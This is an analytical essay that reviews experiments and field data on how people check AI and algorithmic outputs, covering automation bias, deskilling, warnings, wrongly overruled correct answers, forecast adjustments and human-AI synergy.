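A reviewer with all the evidence may see that it doesn't fit an answer and still hesitate to overrule whoever gave it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether this hesitation changes when the answer comes from an AI. The researchers gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work in their own subject, with a draft mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the work's five parts were right. Half the teachers saw work with four parts right, so the true mark was 8 and the draft was too harsh, while the rest saw work with only one part right, so the true mark was 2 and the draft was too lenient. The researchers also randomly attributed the draft mark to either a colleague or an AI grading system.

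Each teacher then gave the mark they thought the work deserved. The outcome was the distance between that mark and the true mark, which would be 3 points for any teacher who kept the draft mark.

| | True mark 8 | True mark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average remaining error, draft from a colleague | 1.39 | 1.93 |
| Average remaining error, draft from an AI | 1.59 | 1.81 |
| Effect of the AI label after adjustment | +0.30 | −0.11 |

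When the draft was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label (0.30 points divided by 1.39), after adjusting for differences in the teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds. Without this adjustment, the difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the draft was too lenient, there was no clear difference between the labels. That estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41), so on its own it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh drafts. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed all the teachers together, they found that the label's effect depended on whether the draft was too harsh or too lenient.

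The experiment compares two sources of a draft mark, but it does not compare review with direct judgement, because every teacher saw the 5. The label also accounts for only a small part of the remaining error, since teachers who thought a colleague had set the mark were still off by 1.39 or 1.93 points on average. Some of that error may come from anchoring on the 5, and some may be ordinary marking, since a teacher with no draft might also have given a student with one right answer 3 points for trying. Separating the two would require a group that marked the work without a draft.

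Teachers also rated the source of the draft on five qualities, including ability and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect when the draft was harsh, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares must overlap, since they add up to more than 100%. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign of a competent machine, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers on average rated the AI as less able than the human colleague even when the draft was harsh. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

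The label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, and an unclear effect among the rest. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology will be better at checking it.

Other work suggests that the source of advice matters less than its content. Sánchez describes a 2021 experiment in which Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. An organisation may therefore not be adding a new weakness when it replaces a junior colleague's drafts with an AI's, though it probably is when it replaces direct judgement with AI drafts.

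### Physicians trained to question AI

If people accept wrong answers because they don't know how AI fails, teaching them should help. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians from Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference works. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

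Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who did not know the participants' groups scored the answers on the quality of the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with partly faulty advice; after adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

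These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the faulty advice did no harm in the other three, the loss in the cases with errors was about twice the average, or about 28 points. A physician would notice this larger loss only by checking those cases separately.

As in the teacher experiment, everyone had access to AI advice, so the gap between the groups may partly reflect the benefit of good advice to the control group rather than harm from faulty advice. If physicians working alone would have scored 75% on these cases, the faulty advice would have hardly lowered their scores, but if they would have scored 85%, it would account for the whole gap. The trial also had no untrained group. Physicians still accepted some errors after 20 hours of teaching, but the teaching may have reduced the number they accepted.

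### When errors become rare

All these experiments used many more wrong answers than a good tool would give. In ordinary work, a reviewer may approve hundreds of right answers before seeing a wrong one. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of human review, draws on earlier research to argue that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a larger share of them. On this view, reviewing a more accurate AI takes less effort partly because people skip some of the checking.

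An invented example shows what follows. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer who spends two minutes on each case catches 60% of them. She works for 33 hours and finds 30 errors, at a cost of 67 minutes each. A better AI then makes only ten errors. If she stays just as alert, she finds six in the same 33 hours, and each now costs about five and a half hours. Her manager may well ask whether that is worth paying for. If she checks less carefully as a result, and her detection rate falls to 30%, the results look like this:

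| | Old AI | Better AI | Better AI, three times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong AI answers | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Share detected | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 30 | 3 | 9 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 7 | 21 |

If the amount of work stays the same, the better AI still leaves fewer errors, even though the reviewer is now half as good at finding them. A falling detection rate is therefore not a reason to keep a worse tool. But when answers become cheaper, people tend to ask for more of them. With three times the cases, slightly more errors get through than before, while the organisation sees only nine errors instead of 30. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they observe, so this organisation would have reason to relax.

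Even a low error rate can produce many mistakes. Kokje and colleagues note that Heathrow Airport handled more than 235,000 international travellers a day in July 2023, so a 2% error rate in checking faces would mean about 4,700 mistakes a day. Higher volume also leaves less time for each case. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. With less time, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. The examiners judged applications directly, which suggests that time pressure makes people lenient whether or not an AI is involved.

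A falling detection rate can also mean that a reviewer has sensibly become more reluctant to overrule a better AI. She will then reject fewer right answers too, and her d′ will stay the same. If she has instead stopped checking the answers, her d′ will fall towards zero.

Direct judges also face rare cases, such as the one traveller in thousands with someone else's passport. In a second experiment, Kokje and colleagues had 78 people match faces with AI advice when 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs showed different men. People leaned more towards answering "match" when mismatches were rare, but overall accuracy did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that rarity is harmless, because the 5% condition had only two mismatches among its 40 pairs. The AI also made three wrong predictions in every 40 pairs throughout, so the experiment did not test what happens when AI errors become rare.

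Evidence on that question is more indirect. Fysh and Bindemann found that after a round in which every AI prediction was right and participants got feedback, people relied on the AI more and made more mistakes when wrong predictions appeared. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, with 175 students, those who had no information about the AI's accuracy accepted its wrong answers more often in the second half of the assisted task than in the first. Both experiments lasted a single session, whereas a radiologist who has used a good tool for two years has had far more time to learn that checking rarely finds an error.

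A direct judge who loses concentration also makes mistakes, but she has to at least glance at the case to produce an answer. A reviewer already has a plausible answer and can approve it without looking at the case. Her approval looks the same in the records whether she spent five minutes reviewing or none.

### What remains when the AI is gone

An AI's wrong answers can keep influencing people after they stop using it. After the assisted part of each experiment, Vicente and Matute told participants that the AI was now off and had them judge 25 more pictures alone. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning got 24% of the pictures with 60% dark cells wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never seen its answers. They were also more likely than the unassisted group to repeat the AI's bias on new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, where neither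 answer was right.

Using an AI may change how accurate people are without it. This matters for any plan that relies on people to take over when an AI fails, and also makes direct judgement harder to compare with review.

Even people who don't adopt a particular bias from an AI may lose skill at a task because they no longer practise it fully. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out these growths. The study covered 1,443 examinations that the doctors carried out without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

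The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist. When the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after exposure to AI, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

Even so, the study can't show that AI caused the fall. Examinations weren't randomly assigned to the periods before and after, and Sánchez lists a change in the mix of patients, seasonal variation and longer trends as other explanations. The fall was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. This surprised the researchers, but it could be partly chance, since a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do less well in the next three. If AI was the cause, the doctors may have lost skill or just got used to waiting for a prompt, a habit that could wear off within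 weeks. A prospective study would be better able to settle this, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports one with doctors of differing experience.

### Warnings and other signals

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute tried this in all three of their experiments, with mixed results. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers from the AI while it was on.

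| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| Second | AI can be biased and make errors | 15–19% |
| | No warning | 24–35% |
| Third | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% |
| | No warning | 35% |

The ranges in the second experiment are for two groups, one whose AI wrongly reported disease and one whose AI wrongly ruled it out. Vicente and Matute conclude that stating an AI's error rate is better than stating its accuracy. The first experiment gives only limited support for this, because people who read "20% wrong" did significantly better than those who read nothing, but not significantly better than those who read "80% correct".

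The general warning worked in the second experiment but had almost no effect in the third, which used the same warning and task. Vicente and Matute still see a benefit in the third experiment after the AI was switched off. People who had read the warning then did about as well as people who had never used the AI, while those who hadn't read it did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly when compared directly, so this benefit is uncertain too.

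Kokje and colleagues found no advantage in stating the AI's accuracy. In their first experiment, they either told participants that the AI was right 95% or 70% of the time or gave no figure, although the same model made all the predictions. What participants were told made no significant difference to how well they did when a prediction was wrong, but with so few wrong predictions, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

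A general warning doesn't tell people which answers to reject. That may not matter for easy pictures of tissue, because anyone who looks again will see the mistake. On hard cases, reviewers also need some sign of which answers are wrong.

In Kokje and colleagues' third experiment, 75 people saw the AI's similarity score for some pairs of faces as well as its prediction. Most of the wrong predictions had scores close to the cut-off between "match" and "mismatch", so the scores could have helped people recognise when to doubt the AI. The participants weren't told what a score near the cut-off meant. Seeing the scores made them more certain of their decisions but improved their accuracy only when the AI was right.

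A plainer signal did better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice on three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light based on the average assessment of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

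The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The traffic light is the more likely cause, because general statements about accuracy have achieved little elsewhere. But the light is also an AI's answer, and physicians may have followed it much as others followed the original advice. The errors that researchers planted were probably also easier for other models to recognise than the errors language models make by themselves. If several models made the same mistake, the light would be green beside a wrong diagnosis, and a physician who had learned to trust it would have one more reason to accept that diagnosis.

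## Rejecting or altering right answers

People taught to doubt an AI reject its answers more readily, so they also reject or alter more of the right ones, like the strict reviewer in the earlier example.

Organisations can easily overlook this under-reliance. When someone overturns a right answer, it is recorded as a correction, and often nobody checks whether the person or the machine was right.

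People may overrule an AI's right answer because they trust their own reading too much, react more strongly to the AI's mistakes than to their own, or want to feel that they have contributed something. They may also believe that the case in front of them is an exception. This reason is the hardest to dismiss because they are sometimes right.

### Overruling an AI lie detector

In meta-analyses, lay people detect lies at about chance level and police officers do little better, so people have little reason to trust their own judgement. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would let an AI detect lies for them.

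Each of 373 participants read ten short statements about experiences such as surgery or a car accident, half of them deceptive. For each statement, they saw an invented AI's verdict on a slider that ran from certain lie to certain truth, then gave their own rating on a similar slider. The AI was right 89% of the time for half the participants and 54% of the time for the rest, and the researchers told participants how accurate their AI was.

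Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen lie, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper sometimes calls these scores accuracy, but they are not percentages of right answers.

| | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right 89% of the time | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| AI right 54% of the time | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People who used the accurate AI lost about a third of its advantage over guessing, and people who used the weak AI were not significantly more accurate than that AI alone. Nobody judged the statements without AI, so the experiment didn't measure how much the accurate AI helped, but it probably helped a lot if people alone are close to chance.

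Overconfidence explains part of the loss. Participants compared themselves with the AI on a scale from 1 (the AI is better) to 10 (I am better). Those with the accurate AI averaged 5.95, slightly in their own favour. The higher people rated themselves, the further they tended to move from the AI's verdicts, though the correlation was modest (0.34).

They were especially reluctant to accept the AI's judgement that a statement was a lie. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated statements about 19 points more truthful than the AI did when it had classified them as lies, but only about 5 points less truthful when it had classified them as true. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty unless they have a strong reason not to, and that they worry about accusing someone falsely. If a false accusation is worse than a missed lie, some of this caution is sensible, even though it lowers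 accuracy. In this study, however, accusations had no consequences for the people accused.

Surprisingly, the paper claims that people moved further from the AI's rating when the AI was more confident. Some of this effect would appear even if people ignored the AI. Someone who rated every statement at 60 would be 15 points away from a hesitant accusation at 45 and 55 points away from a confident one at 5. But that person would also be further from confident verdicts of truth than from hesitant ones, whereas the participants' distance from verdicts of truth hardly varied with the AI's confidence. So people probably did resist confident accusations in particular.

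The researchers assigned the AI's confidence at random, so it was no more likely to be right when its confidence was high. Participants couldn't have known this, and with a real tool whose confidence was a good guide, the same reluctance would reduce accuracy more. How people get the verdict may also affect whether they follow it. In a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, which Loconte and colleagues describe, people who chose to see an AI's verdicts followed its accusations more often than people who saw them automatically.

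### Tutors who overruled more than novices

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. All participants first studied a standard that defines good praise as crediting the student's effort rather than talent. They then judged 20 responses without AI, 20 with a label from GPT-4, and further sets with explanations added. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on 80% of each set.

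| | Tutors alone | Tutors with AI label | Novices alone | Novices with AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors where the AI was right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
| Errors where the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 69.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 74.2% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that experienced tutors often override correct suggestions. But tutors got a quarter of these cases wrong without any AI (first column), and participants gave no answer before seeing the label. Many of the 20.6% may therefore be mistakes that the label did not prevent, rather than right answers that tutors considered and rejected.

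The tutors were also no better at this task than the novices, who scored slightly higher without AI. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who think of themselves as experts than about people who are more accurate. The tutors were younger too, with an average age of 22, compared with 39 for the novices.

Both groups were poor at telling the AI's wrong labels from its right ones, with a d′ of about 0.4 calculated from their error rates. They differed in response bias, as the novices were more inclined to accept labels (c of about 0.9) than the tutors were (about 0.6). Accepting more was the better policy with an AI that was right 80% of the time. If the AI had been right less than about 57% of the time and both groups had behaved as they did, the tutors would have been more accurate. Written reasons for the AI's label made people accept more right labels and more wrong ones,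 with no significant effect on accuracy.

### Seeing the AI fail

Chen and colleagues made sure that the AI's first five labels were right, so that an early mistake wouldn't put people off. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this reaction *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the alternative.

One mistake is only weak evidence that a tool is unreliable. An AI that is right 95% of the time has about a 64% chance of making at least one error in its first 20 answers. Most people who review such a tool will therefore see it fail early, and those who give up on it then will go back to a less accurate judge.

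*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing an older sales forecasting model with an AI. Managers reacted more strongly to poor forecasts from the AI than to equally poor ones from the older kind of model. The researchers think this is because people expect more of AI and feel let down.

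Managers also made smaller changes as the forecasts improved, so they had not dismissed the AI. Because the study compares two kinds of machine, it can't show whether people forgive their own mistakes more easily than an AI's. But McKinley and colleagues show that merely calling a system "AI" can lead people to make larger changes.

### The broken leg

The strongest argument for overrides comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who spent much of his career showing that formulas predict people's behaviour better than experts do. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data.

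The argument holds if you know one decisive fact that the formula lacks, even if the formula is generally the better forecaster. It also applies to a doctor who knows that a patient has stopped taking his pills, and people often use it to defend judges and caseworkers who depart from a risk score.

Most apparent exceptions, though, are less clear than the one in Meehl's example, where nobody could doubt either the fact or its effect. Suppose an AI judges 1,000 yes-or-no cases. It is wrong on all 20 that are real exceptions, like the broken leg, and right on 90% of the ordinary ones. A reviewer spots all 20 exceptions but also sees an exception in 30 ordinary cases, 27 of which the AI got right. If she overrides all 50 answers, she corrects 23 wrong answers and makes 27 right ones wrong, so she would have done better to override nothing, even though she found every real exception.

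Plenty of evidence indicates that extra information helps experts less than they expect. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covers 136 studies that compared human predictions with those of a formula, on matters such as diagnosis, parole and success in training. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the people in eight, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. In most of the studies, the people had all the information the formula used and more, and they never had less than the formula.

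In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year students' grades with those of a formula that used only an aptitude score and school grades. The counsellors also had further test results, an eight-page form the student had filled in, and an interview. Even so, they predicted women's grades about as accurately as the formula and men's grades less accurately. If the interviews had often revealed facts that justified departing from the formula, the counsellors should have clearly outperformed it.

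However, the people in these studies judged the cases directly, rather than seeing the formula's answer and deciding whether to overrule it. A counsellor might have been right about every real exception and still done worse than the formula overall because she was inconsistent about ordinary students. Grove and Meehl's results are therefore strong evidence against replacing a formula with a person, but weaker evidence against letting a person occasionally overrule it. To judge overrides, we need cases where someone saw a machine's answer and changed it.

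### Scoring a changed answer

Companies have kept such records for decades. Software forecasts how much of each product they will sell, and staff called demand planners can change the figure. Planners raise or lower forecasts but hardly ever reject one outright, so the useful test of a change is whether it brings the forecast closer to actual sales.

Suppose the software forecasts 100 units and the company sells 120.

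| Planner's figure | Software's error | Planner's error | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 30 | Worse, because it went the wrong way |
| 110 | 20 | 10 | Better, though it didn't go far enough |
| 130 | 20 | 10 | Better, though it went too far |
| 150 | 20 | 30 | Worse, because it went much too far |

Changing a forecast in the right direction improves it as long as the change is less than twice the software's error. A change of 20 units, for example, can help only if the software was wrong by more than 10. If the software is only 3 units out, a change of 20 makes the forecast worse in either direction. So when the software improves, a planner who keeps making changes of the same size will do more harm, even if she is as good as ever at picking the direction.

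Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, put the score as a formula:

change in error = 100 × (|final forecast − actual| − |software's forecast − actual|) ÷ actual

A negative score means that the planner improved the forecast. If she raises a forecast of 600 to 650 and sales turn out to be 580, the error grows from 20 to 70 and the score is +8.6%. Because the formula divides by actual sales, a forecast can be at most 100% too low but any percentage too high. A few huge overestimates can therefore dominate an average, so it helps to look at the median as well.

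Limiting how much people can change an AI's answers may not protect the right ones. Loconte and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere with a lie-detecting AI that was right 69% of the time. Some people could overrule it completely, while others could only adjust its score within set limits. Accuracy fell to about chance in both cases.

### Sixty thousand sales forecasts

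Fildes and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. For each product forecast, they had the software's figure, the final figure and the actual sales. They also sat in on the meetings where managers agreed the changes. The manufacturers' planners changed between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts. The retailer's planners, who had far more products to get through each week, changed 8% to 14%.

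| Forecasts that planners changed | Average error, before → after | Median error, before → after | Changed in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised (4,013) | 29% → 40% | 20% → 18% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, lowered (3,392) | 47% → 27% | 21% → 16% | 28% |
| Retailer, raised (3,049) | 32% → 65% | 21% → 43% | 51% |
| Retailer, lowered (2,409) | 41% → 29% | 25% → 21% | 21% |

Raising a forecast was riskier than lowering one, which usually improved accuracy. When the manufacturers' planners raised forecasts, the median error fell slightly but the average error rose sharply, which suggests that many small improvements came with some very large overestimates. Overall, their increases and decreases cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points.

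Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, attribute the difference to optimism. Planners hear about a coming promotion from the colleagues who designed it, and expect too much of it. They are more realistic when they lower a forecast. Fildes and Goodwin add that the gain would have been over 20 points if the manufacturers' planners had been allowed only to lower forecasts. That seems to be an average over the lowered forecasts alone. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners changed, the gain is about 9 points, still far more than 3.6.

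Larger changes helped more than smaller ones. Among the manufacturers' increases, 74% of the larger half went in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. For decreases, the figures were 79% and 63%. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the journal version of the research, reports that the smaller changes often made forecasts less accurate.

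Fildes and Goodwin point out that making a large change to a forecast takes courage, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. Planners tend to make large changes only when they have good information. Many of the small changes seemed meant to show that the planner was still doing her job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on, then get tired and accept the rest. This is only an anecdote, but it is more consistent with people wanting to contribute than with people looking for errors.

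The retailer's results look terrible partly because its planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than how much would sell. They would raise the software's forecast of 500 to, say, 550 even if they expected to sell 500. Scoring them against actual sales counts this as a mistake. It may have been reasonable, but the planners had never worked out how much spare stock was worth paying for, and they called the result a "forecast", which could easily mislead their colleagues.

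There are two other reasons for caution about these figures. First, the software was not very good. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than either the software's forecasts or the planners' versions of them, so some of the useful changes probably corrected failings that a modern system wouldn't have. Second, lowering a forecast can help make it come true, because a shop that orders less when a planner expects low demand can't sell more than it has in stock.

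### Changing an AI's forecasts

Better software leaves planners less to correct. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) covers 30 million AI forecasts of a large European retailer's daily sales, by product and shop. On average, the planners' changes did not make the forecasts more accurate. Planners made large increases more often than large decreases, but the increases were often inaccurate, while the decreases were generally better. This qualifies the older finding about size, because a large increase was not a reliable sign that the planner had good information.

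According to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an account from KLU, the German university where two of the researchers worked, planners changed about 5% of the forecasts and improved only half of those. They tended to overcompensate for weather or discounts that the AI had already taken into account. A planner who adds 30% to the ice cream forecast because Saturday will be hot is counting the heat twice, much as the radiologists double-counted what they saw in the X-rays.

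The pattern is fairly general. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically reduced error for only slightly more than half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward changes, particularly large ones, typically improved it.

### When the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't

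Averages like these combine changes based on real information with changes based on none. KLU's account reports that when planners knew something the AI couldn't, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, their chance of improving the forecast rose to more than 70%. Even in these broken-leg cases, nearly three changes in ten failed to help.

Other evidence on extra information is less encouraging. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* cites Goodwin and colleagues' detailed case study of a drug company, in which changes based on additional information brought only slight benefits and often did harm. A planner may know about an event without knowing how much it will affect sales. For example, they may be certain that a rival's shop will close for a week but have little idea whether that will bring in 5% more customers or 50%.

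The best evidence in favour of overrides is a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. When merchants could override the forecasts that fed the chain's stock-management algorithm, profits were 4.92% higher on average than with automation alone. The web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele lists 17,476 products and 24 merchants, so the result doesn't depend on lucky guesses about a few parts, but it comes from one company.

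This experiment measured profit, which may be why people seem to do so much better in it than in the studies that measured accuracy. If running out of a part costs more than storing a spare one, a merchant can increase profits by raising a forecast that was already right. The planners at the British retailer may have been trying to do much the same.

Researchers disagree about when human changes help most. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) found in a retail field experiment that people improved an AI's forecasts most when the forecasts were long-range and uncertainty was low. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from another large retailer, reports that selective overrides helped when past data were scarce or uncertainty was high, and could do harm when managers faced pressure from stakeholders.

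The conflict may be partly due to using "uncertain" for two different situations. When a product is new, the AI has little to go on, but a buyer who has watched similar products may know a good deal. When sales of an old product vary at random, nobody knows anything useful. A person can help only in the first situation. Fildes and colleagues found that planners' changes did more good for products with steadier sales, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

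People also seem to adjust an algorithm's output by similar amounts whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers using an algorithm, cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insights were more valuable, and too little when they weren't. Someone who always compromises will make both errors. Suppose an AI forecasts 100 sales and a shop manager thinks 60, so she enters 80. If her 60 is a hunch and the AI is right, she has added an error of 20. If she chose 60 because she knows the road outside will be closed, and sales are 60, her forecast is still 20 too high. To avoid both errors, she would have to change fewer forecasts, but by larger amounts.

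### Telling useful overrides from harmful ones

Researchers can't tell from a count of overrides whether a reviewer is correcting wrong answers or changing right ones. They need the AI's original answer, the reviewer's final answer and the true answer for every case, including those she left unchanged. Many systems save only the final version, which makes the comparison impossible. If the reviewer also records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, researchers can distinguish right answers that she rejected from mistakes that the AI failed to prevent. The tutoring experiment could not make this distinction.

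Before anyone learns the outcome, the study also has to record what information she had that the AI lacked. Fildes and Goodwin found that planners could explain almost any movement in a sales graph. Planners said that customers had stocked up because they expected a price rise, but that the year before, high interest rates had kept customers from stocking up ahead of one. A useful record would therefore include a fact that someone else can check, such as a road closure on Friday, and not just say that the figure looked too low. In a survey of forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded the reasons for changes, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

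With these records, researchers can compare changes based on a fact the AI lacked with changes that weren't. If only the first kind helps, the company can ask for such a fact before it accepts an override. If neither kind helps, planners aren't improving the forecasts even when they know something the AI doesn't. If a particular fact, such as a road closure, keeps proving useful, it may be better to give it to the AI, since software could weigh it consistently and planners wouldn't have to remember it every time.

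The record should also state the reviewer's aim, because a planner who wants enough stock for a busy week should give a different number from one who wants the most likely sales figure. The company can then score the AI's figure and the planner's against the same outcome, provided the product didn't sell out.

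## Experiments that compare the person alone, the AI alone and the reviewed result

The sales records show whether planners improved the software's forecasts, but not how well the planners would have forecast without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the experiments they could find that scored the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

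The search covered work published between January 2020 and June 2023. It returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 met the conditions for inclusion. These papers reported 106 experiments and 370 separate results, because many experiments tested several versions of a tool or scored people in more than one way. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are mostly about people reviewing AI output.

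Some experiments counted right answers and others measured errors in a price or a rating. Vaccaro and colleagues put the results on one scale using *Hedges' g*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. Suppose people working alone get 70% of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of them score between 60% and 80%. If reviewers average 76.4%, g is 0.64, and a typical reviewer does better than about 74% of the people working alone. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

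You need the standard deviation of people's scores to convert g into percentage points. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the same g of 0.64 would mean a gain of 3.2 points.

| Person with AI, compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
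| The worse of the two | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

So there was augmentation on average, but no synergy. People with AI could do better on average than the person alone, and perhaps than the AI alone, yet worse than whichever was better in each experiment, because the person was better in some experiments and the AI in others.

### Who was better alone

Whether the person or the AI did better alone had the strongest influence on synergy. In the 121 results where the person was better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). In the 249 where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54), though still much better than the person.

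The overall average depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose to study. Weighting 0.46 and −0.54 by the number of results gives −0.21, close to the reported −0.23. If researchers had chosen equal numbers of tasks of each kind, the average would have been about −0.04.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). It had 225 participants and three tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same across the three tasks. Some participants also read descriptions of how accurate the AI was on particular kinds of cases.

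| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird images |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. A rough calculation for the hotel reviews is consistent with this. If the person and the AI made mistakes independently, exactly one of them would be right on 48% of the reviews, and it would be the AI in 69% of those cases. To score 69% overall, people would have had to pick the right answer in about 60% of the cases where only one was right, so always siding with the AI would have been more accurate.

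For the bird images, exactly one of the two, the person or the AI, would be right on 36% of the images, and it would be the person on 61% of those. To reach 90% accuracy overall, people would have had to pick the right answer on about 86% of those images. They seem to have been good at recognising when the AI was right and they were wrong.

The explanation is still a hypothesis, partly because a gain on one task and a loss on another could happen without any difference in this ability. A reviewer who picked the right answer in 65% of such cases on both tasks would score 82% on the birds, slightly better than the person alone, and 71% on the hotel reviews, slightly worse than the AI alone. People who give their own opinion too much weight, as the radiologists reading chest X-rays did, would also lose little accuracy when their opinion is better than the AI's and a lot when it isn't.

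No one randomly assigned people to be better or worse than the AI, and the bird and hotel review tasks also differ in other ways. People may see at a glance from a photograph that the AI has named the wrong bird, while a fake hotel review may contain nothing they can check. A better test would use the same AI and the same cases for everyone, but train only half the participants in the task.

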